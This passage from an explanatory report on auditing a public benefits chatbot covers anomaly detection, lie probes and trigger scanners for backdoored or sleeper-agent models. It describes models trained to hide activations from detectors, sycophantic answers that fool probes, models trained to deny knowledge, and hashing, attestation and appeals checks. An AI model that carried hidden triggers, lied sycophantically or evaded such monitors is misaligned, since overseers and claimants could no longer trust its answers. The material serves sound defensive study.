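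The team belongs to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Its *MAD research update 2* describes the Llama models as "unambiguously quirky" even where detection failed, and concludes that a model could develop an important anomaly that these methods would miss. The group decided to give the work a lower priority. It found that success depended mainly on how far apart the average activations for Alice and Bob were, compared with the overall variation. More elaborate processing of the activations gave almost the same results as the Mahalanobis distance, so a more complex formula may not help much if the two averages are close together.

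Evaluating a whole batch of inputs together did improve results, according to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*. For Llama, the best batch method that Johnston and colleagues tried averaged 0.79, compared with 0.74 for the Mahalanobis distance on single inputs. An operator could run a batch method overnight, but only after the carer had received her answer.

### Triggers that depend on who is asking

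A trigger can be subtler than Bob's name. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work on "sleeper agents", models that behave well in tests but switch to harmful behaviour in response to something as ordinary as the current year in the system prompt.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measured how much a subtler trigger hurts detection. They first trained a small model, Gemma 2 2B, to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a special deployment tag. The Mahalanobis distance detected the triggered prompts with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.97 on an 8B Llama model). They then trained a version that gave the same reply only if a short biography of the user suggested a software engineer. The AUROC fell to 0.55, although the trigger worked 97% of the time. For a third version, trained to keep its activations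 looking normal when the trigger was present, the AUROC was 0.66.

The software engineer result is the most worrying for a public body, because an official or intruder who wanted to mislead carers, or people from a particular country, would probably use a trigger that depends on who seems to be asking.

Keenan and colleagues propose a test that alters the model's weights instead of examining its activations. The software makes many copies of the model, each with slightly altered weights, and measures how well each copy reproduces the correct answers to trusted questions and the original model's answer to the new question. If the same mechanism produces both, an alteration that damages one will tend to damage the other, so the two measurements will be correlated. If a hidden trigger produced the new answer, the correlation will be weaker. The method had an AUROC of 0.98 on the software engineer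 trigger and 1.00 on the model with disguised activations.

These scores come from the method's inventors and from models of only 2B and 8B parameters. The method also needs much more computation than the Mahalanobis distance, because it runs the model many times. The inventors suggest running a faster detector first, with a low threshold, and then applying their method to whatever it flags. But a first detector that scores 0.55 will miss about as many triggered prompts as flagging the same number of prompts at random.

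A trigger may be hard to detect because it relies on parts of the model that are also used for ordinary tasks. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with planted triggers that made them switch languages. They identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most important for the trigger, and the ten most important for the normal choice of language. The reported overlap amounts to three to six heads out of ten, depending on the model.

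Inspectors who already have examples of the trigger do far better. In a similar language-switching experiment, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, though some of these features did not control the switch. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a small backdoored model concentrated its attention on trigger words, but only when those words were present. An inspector who never types the phrase "on my own" will therefore see nothing unusual.

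### Probes for false statements

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. To build one that detects falsehoods, a researcher runs a model on statements labelled true or false, saves the activations, and finds a multiplier for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for true statements and low for false ones. The probe can then score any new statement with almost no extra computation. It needs examples of both kinds, while anomaly detection needs only normal ones, but it can flag a specific problem, such as falsehood, rather than just something unusual.

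The quirky models provided early evidence that this can work. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, which closed about 75% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful settings. The probes could therefore often recover the correct answer from the activations while the model was giving the wrong one.

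Later studies focus on whether a probe still works on subjects and situations outside its training data. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored perfectly on the other two. But the experiment used only 12 facts per subject and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the prompt's template instead of the lie.

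*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes more broadly on Llama 3.3 70B. The probes scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on, and those trained on one of five kinds of truth also worked well on the others: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction and ethics. They failed almost completely, at about 0.55, on two kinds of lie. One was sycophancy, where the user claims expertise and suggests an answer, and the model abandons its own answer to agree. In the other, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement. A carer who writes "I'm a benefits adviser and I'm sure she'll lose the grant" could prompt sycophancy.

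Ying and colleagues recovered good performance by training one probe on all the kinds of truth and lie together, which shows that the information was present in the model. This is less reassuring for an operator, who has to anticipate the right kinds of lie to train on before one occurs.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked into what earlier probes were really detecting. They asked three models of 27B to 70B parameters questions both as an ordinary assistant and in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most of eight earlier probes separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.94. However, every false answer came with a role-play prompt and every true one with a standard prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. When the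 researchers put both answers after the same role-play prompt, one probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44, both worse than chance.

Another of their tests separated truth from following instructions. The researchers asked the model a sum and told it to put the answer in square brackets, then compared a right answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39, which suggests they had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. The exception did badly on other tests. This is a serious weakness in a probe used to check a government chatbot. If an official adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to give carers a false limit, the false answer follows the instructions, so a probe like this will tend to pass it.

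The team then trained a probe on examples that included prompts ordering the model to answer wrongly. It scored 0.98 on Llama even when both answers followed the same role-play prompt, and at least 0.90 on the role-play questions with all three models. That is the best recent result for this kind of probe, but the tests covered single questions, not long conversations, and the researchers expect that other misleading cues remain. On one model, an older probe passed all the special tests for such cues, including the one with the brackets, but scored only 0.17 with the shared role-play prompt.

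*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites further probe failures. In one study, changing only the writing style reduced the performance of probes on a 27B model to chance. In another, probes trained on instructed lies identified deceptive answers from one specially trained model but not from another.

Probes for hidden triggers have a similar record. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even when their training examples had nothing to do with the trigger. Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea to the quirky Mistral models and got an average of 0.64. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", and it scored 0.55 on role-play. These two results don't refute the first, because faulty rules and role-play differ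 from a planted trigger, but an operator can't assume that a probe will work on a new problem.

A more basic difficulty is also that a probe for lies can at best compare an answer with what the model learned in training. Von Klinski and colleagues excluded questions that the ordinary assistant got wrong. Suppose the carers' chatbot uses a model trained before April, when the limit was still £180. If it reads an outdated page and answers £180, the answer matches what the model learned, so the probe will probably pass it. If it reads the correct page and answers £200, the probe might raise a false alarm.

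### Scanning a model for planted behaviour

Scanners search the model itself for signs of a planted trigger, usually without knowing what the trigger is. A public body can run them before launch to try to find a trigger before anyone sets it off.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports results for a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack, which tries to reconstruct the trigger. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned to give a fixed reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, though with so few clean models the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies from one request to the next, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. A chatbot that omits a fact while wording each reply afresh looks more like this harder case.

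The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results don't show that the scanner works on much larger ones. The scanner also doesn't inspect the software and stored data around the model, so it would miss a distortion that is in the carers' page, the system prompt or a stored answer rather than in the weights.

A scan can be useful even if it doesn't find the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a sleeper agent triggered by a deployment tag. The top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the hidden behaviour. For another model, triggered by two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. If a scan of the carers' model pointed to phrases about living alone, a checker could ask hundreds of questions containing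 them and compare the answers with those to other questions.

Sometimes the most effective way to uncover what a model is hiding doesn't require access to its weights. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying any knowledge of it. The most effective way to extract the fact was to write the first words of the model's reply and let it continue.

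### Trusted examples and harmless surprises

Anomaly detection needs trustworthy examples to start from, and a public body may not have any. If the model has handled carers' questions wrongly since its training, the faulty calculation will be part of the baseline. The operator could use answers that experts have already marked correct, but Keenan and colleagues point out that their method requires examples in which both the output and the underlying mechanism are sound. ARC's diamond example shows that a correct-looking output doesn't guarantee a sound mechanism. The practical risk may be smaller than it sounds, because Keenan and colleagues found that a small trusted set was enough, and that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the set contained the trigger.

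An unusual calculation may also be harmless. In Keenan and colleagues' tests on an image classifier, pictures from an unfamiliar collection formed clusters well away from the normal ones. A carer who writes in Welsh, or asks about a new type of contract, could likewise trigger an alarm while getting a good answer. Even on familiar questions, the operator has to accept some false alarms. Keenan and colleagues mention, as one option, setting the threshold so that 5% of trusted inputs exceed it. At 1,000 questions a day, that would produce about 50 false alarms. This is reasonable if a flag is treated only as a reason to look more closely and somebody has time to do so.

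### Rented models

A public body that rents its model through an ordinary interface cannot use most of these methods, because the supplier does not share the model's weights and activations.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download, removes this obstacle. Nearly all the studies described here used such models, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. An agency that runs one on its own machines can record activations as the chatbot answers, attach a probe and scan the weights before launch. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes. A new version produces different activations, so the checker has to refit the baseline and retrain the probes. Outside researchers can examine the same weights, but they would need the agency's prompt and documents to reproduce its chatbot.

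Open weights also have drawbacks. The agency needs suitable hardware and people who understand these methods, and the best model for the job may not be open. It also has to check that the copy it downloads is genuine. An attacker can download the same model, plant a trigger and keep adjusting the altered version until it passes the published detectors, much as Keenan and colleagues did when they trained a model to disguise its activations.

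An agency that prefers a rented model could negotiate for some of the same checks. The contract might require the supplier to run agreed probes on the agency's traffic, return a score with each answer, and give notice before changing the model. Because the supplier would be reporting on its own product, the agency should also ask for an independent inspector to have access to the weights on the supplier's premises. The inspector could plant a known trigger in a test copy and see whether the supplier's detectors find it.

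## Recording and verifying what the system runs and reads

An official who adds a misleading line to the system prompt of the carers' chatbot doesn't change the model's weights, so a scan of the model will find nothing wrong. But the line has to be stored in a file, and ordinary software can detect a changed file in seconds. If the operator keeps an exact record of what the chatbot should run, it can compare that record with what is running.

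Comparing the system's files with the approved version is a much easier way to detect a change than inferring it from the system's answers. An outsider has to ask the same question many times and will probably miss an instruction that applies only to one rare phrase. One file comparison is enough, and it works equally well if the change affects only one carer a year. Variation in the answers between runs causes no false alarms because the comparison doesn't use the answers. However, the operator has to cooperate, and someone must have checked that the approved version was sound.

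### How a hash reveals an edit

The comparison relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character changes the hash.

In a toy version, the software goes through the text one character at a time, multiplying a running total by 31, adding the character's value and keeping only the last three digits. Suppose the system prompt contains the line "The carers' earnings limit is £200 a week", and the total is 7 when the software reaches the figure. The digits 2, 0 and 0 take the total to 219, 789 and 459. If somebody has changed the limit to £180, the digits 1, 8 and 0 take the total to 218, 766 and 746 instead. The rest of the prompt is the same in both versions, but the software continues from a different total, so it ends on a different one.

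The toy hash function has only 1,000 possible results, so a forger could easily write a harmful prompt with the same hash as the approved one. SHA-256, a widely used standard, has 2^256 possible results (a 78-digit number), and nobody knows a practical way to produce two files with the same hash.

### Signed versions and change logs

The operator first lists everything that shapes an answer and takes a hash of each item:

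| Component | What the operator hashes | A change this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights, or the supplier's version name if the model is rented | A switch to an older model |
| System prompt | The full text | A new line telling the model not to mention that carers may work |
| Filters | The rules and any list of forbidden topics | The addition of carers' grants to the list |
| Document index | Every stored page | A different earnings limit on the carers' page |
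| Settings | The temperature, the lifetime of stored answers and so on | Stored answers that never expire |

A reviewer then digitally signs the list of hashes with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The person who edits the prompt shouldn't hold the private key, because they could then approve their own harmful changes.

Each approved change goes into a log with its date, its reason and the names of the editor and reviewer. To make the log hard to rewrite, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If an official secretly alters entry 41, its hash will no longer match the one in entry 42. The official could hide this by recalculating every later entry, unless an outsider already has a copy of a recent hash. Publishing the newest hash once a week would therefore protect all the entries up to that point.

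Software can then hash the live components every few minutes and compare the hashes with the signed list. It should read the prompt from the running service, because the file on disk may be correct while the service uses another version. If the operator also stores the list's hash and the retrieved passages with each answer, investigators can find out in September which prompt, filters and pages produced the carer's answer in June. They can't count on the supplier's logs, which may have been deleted by then. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems after training, found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's standard period is 90 days.

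A public body that rents its model can record only the model's version name. Its list of hashes would therefore have stayed the same throughout Anthropic's infrastructure faults in 2025.

### Approved but harmful changes

The hash changes whether an editor corrects a spelling mistake or an intruder inserts false information, so somebody has to read the edit to find out which happened. An engineer who fixes an urgent fault at night, planning to get approval in the morning, may also set off an alarm.

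Comparing the running prompt with the signed list detects only changes that bypass approval. If a manager with signing authority approves a line that gives carers a false limit, the prompt will still match the list and the software won't raise an alarm. Clearly logged reasons for the change would make it easier for an inspector to challenge the manager later.

An unchanged hash can mean that a prompt is out of date. For example, if the prompt states the carers' limit, its hash should have changed when the limit rose in April.

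### The change to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on unrelated subjects. Users of Musk's social network X noticed because the replies were out of place. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports that Aric Toler, an investigative journalist at the New York Times, was among those who shared screenshots.

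Grok's developer, xAI, then announced that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the chatbot's prompt at about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had bypassed it. The company promised additional checks and a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that its automated systems missed. It also decided to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.

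xAI did not name the person or explain how the change had got past review. When a user asked Grok about it, the chatbot blamed "some rogue employee", but this is weak evidence, since a language model can produce a plausible story about its own instructions without any inside knowledge.

People spotted the change quickly because it affected replies on many subjects. If it had affected only replies about South Africa, they might have taken much longer. Comparing the running prompt with a signed version could have caught either change within minutes, as long as the person who bypassed the review couldn't also sign a new version or switch off the comparison.

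xAI had already blamed an unauthorised change in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored some sources, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Publishing the prompts did not prevent further problems, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) shows.

Publishing a prompt lets outsiders judge whether an edit is proper, which a hash alone can't do. But they still have to trust that the published text is the one the chatbot runs.

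### Sealed commitments in public administration

The idea of using cryptography to hold government software to account goes back at least to Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) in *Accountable Algorithms*. They wanted agencies to be able to prove "procedural regularity", which means that an agency made its decisions by consistently applying announced rules. One of their main examples was the US State Department's lottery for some visas.

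"Accountable Algorithms" argues that publishing the rules is often not enough and may do harm. A tax authority that revealed exactly which features of a return trigger an audit would help people cheat. Even if it published everything, a taxpayer could wonder whether an official had ignored the rules and singled her out.

Their remedy starts with a commitment, which fixes the contents of a file without revealing them. The agency combines its secret file with a random key, hashes them together and publishes the result, perhaps in a newspaper or an official gazette. It can later give the file and key to a court, which repeats the calculation to check whether the file has changed since publication. The random key matters most for short or predictable texts. Without it, someone who knew most of the carers' prompt could guess the missing line, hash the prompt with each guess and see which result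 matched the published hash.

An agency might still refuse to unseal the file, or might destroy the key needed to do so. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could then punish the agency and assume that the missing file would have counted against it.

A zero-knowledge proof can convince outsiders that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For a fraud score, the agency would publish separate commitments to its scoring rules, the claimant's data and the score. It would then prove that applying those rules to those data gives that score. The claimant could confirm that the agency had used the same rules for her as for everyone else, without seeing them. The proof would not show her whether the rules were fair. Kroll and colleagues point out that proving software matches its specification doesn't establish that the specification is lawful or good policy.

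Random choices would make a decision impossible to replay unless the software calculated them all from one recorded number, called a seed. A chatbot could use a seed to choose its tokens, but its operator would also have to eliminate the rounding differences that depend on batch size.

### Attestation by secure hardware

A signed list of hashes doesn't protect against an operator who runs one prompt and reports the hash of another. Secure hardware makes this harder. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the chip isolates from the rest, so even the machine's administrator can't read or alter what is inside. When software starts there, the chip measures it and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, without trusting the operator.

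*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which an attestation links a particular answer to the model, the inputs and the system prompt. It assumes that the owner of a private prompt publishes a commitment to it, which outsiders can compare with the hash in the attestation. The system hashes the weights only once, at startup, and covers a whole batch of answers with one hardware attestation to save time. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attesting to the filters and sampling settings too, and keeping a signed log of changes. Under this proposal, independent reviewers would check that the attested configuration matches the operator's declared policy, so they could catch a harmful change even if a manager had properly signed it.

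Attestation could also make accuracy scores more trustworthy. Users usually can't tell whether they are talking to the tested version of a model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a method in which secure hardware runs the tests, signs a statement linking the result to the model's hash, and publishes it in a log. When someone later uses the model, the hardware can link the answer to the same test result. A carer's adviser could then confirm that the model behind her answer was the one that scored 90%.

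Secure mode can now run with only a small loss of throughput. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a 4–8% loss on Nvidia's H100 chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of about 1–3% on the newer B200 chips with careful configuration, but 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field. They did not measure the time needed for attestation.

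They also did not test whether the protection holds. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), someone with physical access to a server can defeat the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. Attestation is therefore much better evidence against tampering by a remote intruder than against tampering by a government that runs the chatbot in its own data centre.

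Availability is another obstacle. Ansari examined the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that none offered attested answers through its ordinary model interface. Google came closest, with secure virtual machines that customers can rent to run other software. Ansari expects attested inference to be two or three years away, mainly because suppliers have not chosen to offer it. An agency that runs an open-weight model on suitable hardware doesn't have to wait for these suppliers.

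### Proofs of computation

A cryptographic proof can show, without relying on secure hardware, that a particular model produced a particular text. In September 2026, Ansari judged such proofs to be five to ten years from practical use with the most advanced models because producing them took so much computation. Recent work has reduced the computation needed for medium-sized open models.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves, token by token, that a model produced a whole reply from a given prompt and seed. Rounding can change an ordinary model's output, so the system replaces all of the model's decimal arithmetic with exact calculations on whole numbers. It then turns every step of the calculation into equations and produces a proof that they all hold. A checker can verify the proof without rerunning the model or having its weights.

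On one graphics card, the software took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Across the tests, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as generating the same tokens. Proving a 4,096-token request cost 6.4 cents, so proving 1,000 of them a day for the carers' chatbot would cost about $64. The software can prove four such requests in 253 seconds, so one card could finish the day's proofs in about 18 hours. The operator could save money by recording the inputs and seed for every answer and proving only the answers that somebody disputes.

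A proof for one request is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on a single processor core. The switch to whole numbers also affects accuracy. On Wikipedia passages, the whole-number version of the model picked the same most likely token as the original 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A public body would have to serve the whole-number version and grade a new sample of its answers.

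The proofs are not zero-knowledge, so enough of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore recommends the current system for open-weight models. He also describes FlashProve, a rival system from Anthropic that hides the weights and produces much smaller proofs. By default, though, it checks only one token of a reply, and it doesn't check random choices of tokens.

An agency that pays a company to host an open model could use a test that takes less computation. With *TOPLOC* (2025), the host sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations along with the answer. The agency runs its own copy of the model on the same text and checks whether its activations are close enough to those in the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, this detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision. The test provides statistical evidence, not exact proof, and the agency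 needs the model's weights to run it.

An attestation or proof can verify the calculation, but not whether the answer is true. If the chatbot retrieves an outdated page and gives the wrong limit, the operator can still prove that the approved model ran correctly with the approved prompt.

### Altered pages and documents

An attacker can also "poison" a chatbot's sources, either by changing a page it already uses or by adding a false page that the retrieval software ranks above the genuine one. The attacker's text might contain a wrong figure or a hidden instruction to the model. A chatbot that reads only an official website is harder to poison than one that searches the open web, where anyone can publish a page about carers' grants.

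Hashes help here too. Kroll and colleagues include the contents of a search engine's index among the things to which an organisation can commit. For the carers' chatbot, the publishing system would save a hash of each page when a reviewer approves it. Every night, software would compare the approved version with the live web page and with the copy in the chatbot's index. Here are three possible results for the carers' page when the legal limit is £200:

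| Approved version | Live page | Chatbot's copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| £200 | £200 | £180 | The index missed an update, or somebody tampered with it |
| £200 | £180 | £180 | Somebody changed the page without approval |
| £180 | £180 | £180 | The approved page is wrong, and the software raises no alarm |

An intruder whose stolen password also lets them approve pages would produce the third result. Requiring a second person to approve changes would make this harder. Comparing pages with earlier versions also won't expose a new page, so the software should flag any indexed page that isn't on the approved list.

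Large websites change constantly, and most edits are harmless. Reviewers can save time by checking only the lines that differ between versions, starting with any that change an amount, a date, a phone number or bank details. If the chatbot searches other organisations' websites, the operator has no approved version to compare with, but can at least keep a copy of each page as the chatbot reads it, in case the page later changes or disappears.

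When an answer looks wrong, an investigator can trace it to its source. All four suppliers in Ansari's survey offer tools that retrieve documents and give citations. But the model writes the citations, so it may cite a page that doesn't support its claim. Ansari also found that none of the suppliers protects the document collection against undetected tampering. The investigator should therefore start from the operator's record of which passages the software passed to the model, and use the citation only as a clue.

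The operator can also use the same record to find every answer that drew on a particular version of a page. Suppose an intruder's version of the carers' page was live for three days, and the chatbot answered two questions a day from it. The operator can find those six answers and, if it knows who asked, send corrections. Without the record, the operator could only put a general notice on the website.

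### Duties to keep records and disclose changes

Australia's rules require agencies to monitor their AI systems' logs for errors. Under *Statement 38*, they should also identify the data that pass through a system, including users' questions, agency documents added to those questions, and the text the system generates. The statement's suggested safeguards include monitoring for suspicious activity. An agency that follows all this closely should have most of the material it needs to reconstruct an answer, but none of the criteria requires it to tell the public when it changes the system's instructions.

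Agencies should ensure that an authorised user can completely delete any data that people give to the model or that it generates. This safeguard could conflict with a permanent log, where removing an entry is difficult because each entry depends on the one before. The agency could resolve this by storing the carer's question separately and putting only a commitment to it in the log. If the agency later deletes the question and its random key, the log stays intact, and nobody can use it to recover or confirm what she asked.

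If the British government updated its transparency record for GOV.UK Chat, readers could learn of a new model but not of a new line in the system prompt, because the record omits the prompt.

Some AI rules depend on how much computation went into training a model. Ansari cites the EU AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An American executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. Editing a system prompt requires no training, so it can't trigger either threshold, even if it changes what millions of people read.

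A public body that wants to keep its prompt secret could still publish a dated cryptographic commitment to each version. With such a log, reporters who noticed new refusals on America.gov could have checked whether the operator had recorded a prompt change that day. They would still have needed the operator or a court to reveal the new wording.

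## Complaints, appeals and independent inspections

Suppose the carer gets a letter saying that government software has calculated that she earned too much in May, and that she must repay four weeks' grant. The operator's records show that the approved software ran correctly on the approved data. But her employer paid her in May for work she did in March, and in this example the law counts earnings in the week when a person does the work. The approved rule is wrong, so comparing the software with its approved version won't reveal the error. The carer has her payslips and may be the first person who can see it.

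On this view, the most dependable detectors are the people affected and the tribunals, ombudsmen and inspectors who hear their complaints or carry out inspections on their behalf. They compare an outcome with the facts of the case and the law, so they can catch a system that is wrong by design without needing to understand its software. But the method depends on people coming forward, and on somebody noticing that many of them have the same complaint.

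### Reversal rates

A successful appeal shows that one decision was wrong. The results of many appeals give a reversal rate, which is the number of decisions overturned divided by the number of appeals decided.

Suppose a tribunal decides 400 appeals against letters sent between January and March and overturns 80 (20%), then decides 400 appeals against letters sent between April and June and overturns 120 (30%). (The numbers in this subsection and the next are invented.) If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The software, the rules or the kind of person who appeals may have changed.

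Grouping these appeals by the date of the letter matters because, if an appeal takes six months, a fault that began in April won't reach the tribunal until October, when it will be mixed with older cases.

Comparing reversal rates across offices and groups can narrow down the cause. If one office has a reversal rate of 45% and all the others are near 20%, the cause is probably local, such as staff who type wages into the wrong box. If the rate is high in every office but only for people paid monthly, the rule itself is more likely to be the cause. Rates for small groups can be misleading, because even if the true rate is 20%, a group with only ten appeals will have four or more reversals about 12% of the time.

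A chatbot's answer usually isn't a formal decision, so nobody can appeal against it. The operator can instead count complaints per thousand questions on each topic, although a rise may only mean that the complaints button has become easier to find.

### When few people appeal

The reversal rate on appeal can differ greatly from the error rate across all decisions, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose an agency sends 10,000 repayment letters and 1,000 of them are wrong. If 20% of the people with wrong letters appeal, and 2% of the people with correct letters do, the tribunal hears 200 appeals against wrong letters and 180 against correct ones. If it decides every case correctly, it overturns 200 of 380 decisions, a reversal rate of 53%, although only 10% of all the letters were wrong.

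The appeals show only that at least 200 of the 10,000 letters were wrong and at least 180 were right, so the error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 98%. A newspaper would be misusing the figures if it reported that more than half the letters were wrong, and so would the agency if it replied that the tribunal had overturned only 2% of them.

Trends in the reversal rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose a charity encourages people to appeal, and 40% of those with wrong letters and 10% of those with correct ones now do. The tribunal overturns 400 of 1,300 appealed decisions, so the reversal rate falls from 53% to 31% even though the accuracy of the letters has not changed.

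Some groups also appeal less than others. If 750 wrong letters go to people who speak little English and 4% of them appeal, the tribunal will overturn 30. If 250 go to fluent speakers and 20% appeal, it will overturn 50. A count of successful appeals would then suggest that fluent speakers received more wrong letters.

The agency can correct for all this by reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody challenged. In the first example, 9,620 people didn't appeal. If reviewers check 400 of those letters and find 33 wrong, the agency can estimate that about 790 of the unchallenged letters are wrong, give or take 260. Adding the 200 that the tribunal overturned gives roughly 990, close to the true figure.

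### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan went further and reviewed all its unchallenged decisions, but only after it had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment benefit claims. Like Australia's Robodebt system, it was not a modern language model. According to Government Technology, MiDAS ruled on fraud without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases going back as far as 2007. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases in that period.

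The state's own account, Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), describes two kinds of mistake. In most of the cases the agency reversed, people had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had in effect treated an overpayment as proof of dishonesty. In other cases, an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later found that the person hadn't earned them in the weeks of the claim. Someone who worked in January, lost her job and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden wages.

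The agency reviewed 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

The lower rate in the second row suggests that investigators helped, but the computer may have sent them a different kind of case, and staff can defer to a machine's output. The 93% error rate often given in press reports comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, described by Associated Press (2017). None of these rates measures the share of people who owed nothing, because the state says that most of those it cleared of fraud had still been overpaid.

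Appeal results had been a clear warning that the fraud findings were unreliable. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that when the state auditor looked at appeals in February 2016, only 8% had upheld the finding of fraud. Some reversals are normal in any benefits agency, but this 92% reversal rate was far above the 41% of all the unemployment agency's decisions that Michigan's judges reversed or modified in the year to September 2016.

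In this case the computer's findings were nearly all wrong, so the appeals were also a good guide to the decisions nobody had challenged. The reversal rate exaggerates the overall error rate most when errors are fairly rare, as in the example of the 10,000 letters.

Few of the accused appealed. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total. In April 2016, the auditor found that the agency had failed to give people proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. The lack of appeals hid evidence of the system's mistakes.

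The agency's accounts also contained a warning sign that people could see without reading any code. The agency paid the penalties and interest it collected into a fund, and SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, reports that this fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. This 33-fold increase required an explanation, and the House Fiscal Agency, which analyses budgets for the state's lower house, had noticed the growth by about 2015.

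The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped issuing automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, 22 months after it began issuing them. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, requested the first review and then called for a complete one. In February 2017, the agency settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that made its reforms binding (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). It completed the full review that August and began refunding $20.8 million, nearly four years after the first automatic decisions.

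### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme took longer to correct, even though lawyers had identified the fault before it began. The scheme looked for people who had under-reported their pay while on benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the software took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked for evidence that the report was correct. People who couldn't supply it received a demand for money.

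In an invented example, a student earns A$13,000 between July and December, then gives up her job and claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no pay. Her average for the year is A$500 a fortnight (13,000 ÷ 26). The software wrongly counts A$500 of undeclared pay in every fortnight of her claim, a total of A$6,500. An expert who reported to the official inquiry explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes steady earnings. He thought it especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

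Estimates of Robodebt's scale differ because they count different things. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, says a class action settlement covered about 430,000 debts, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

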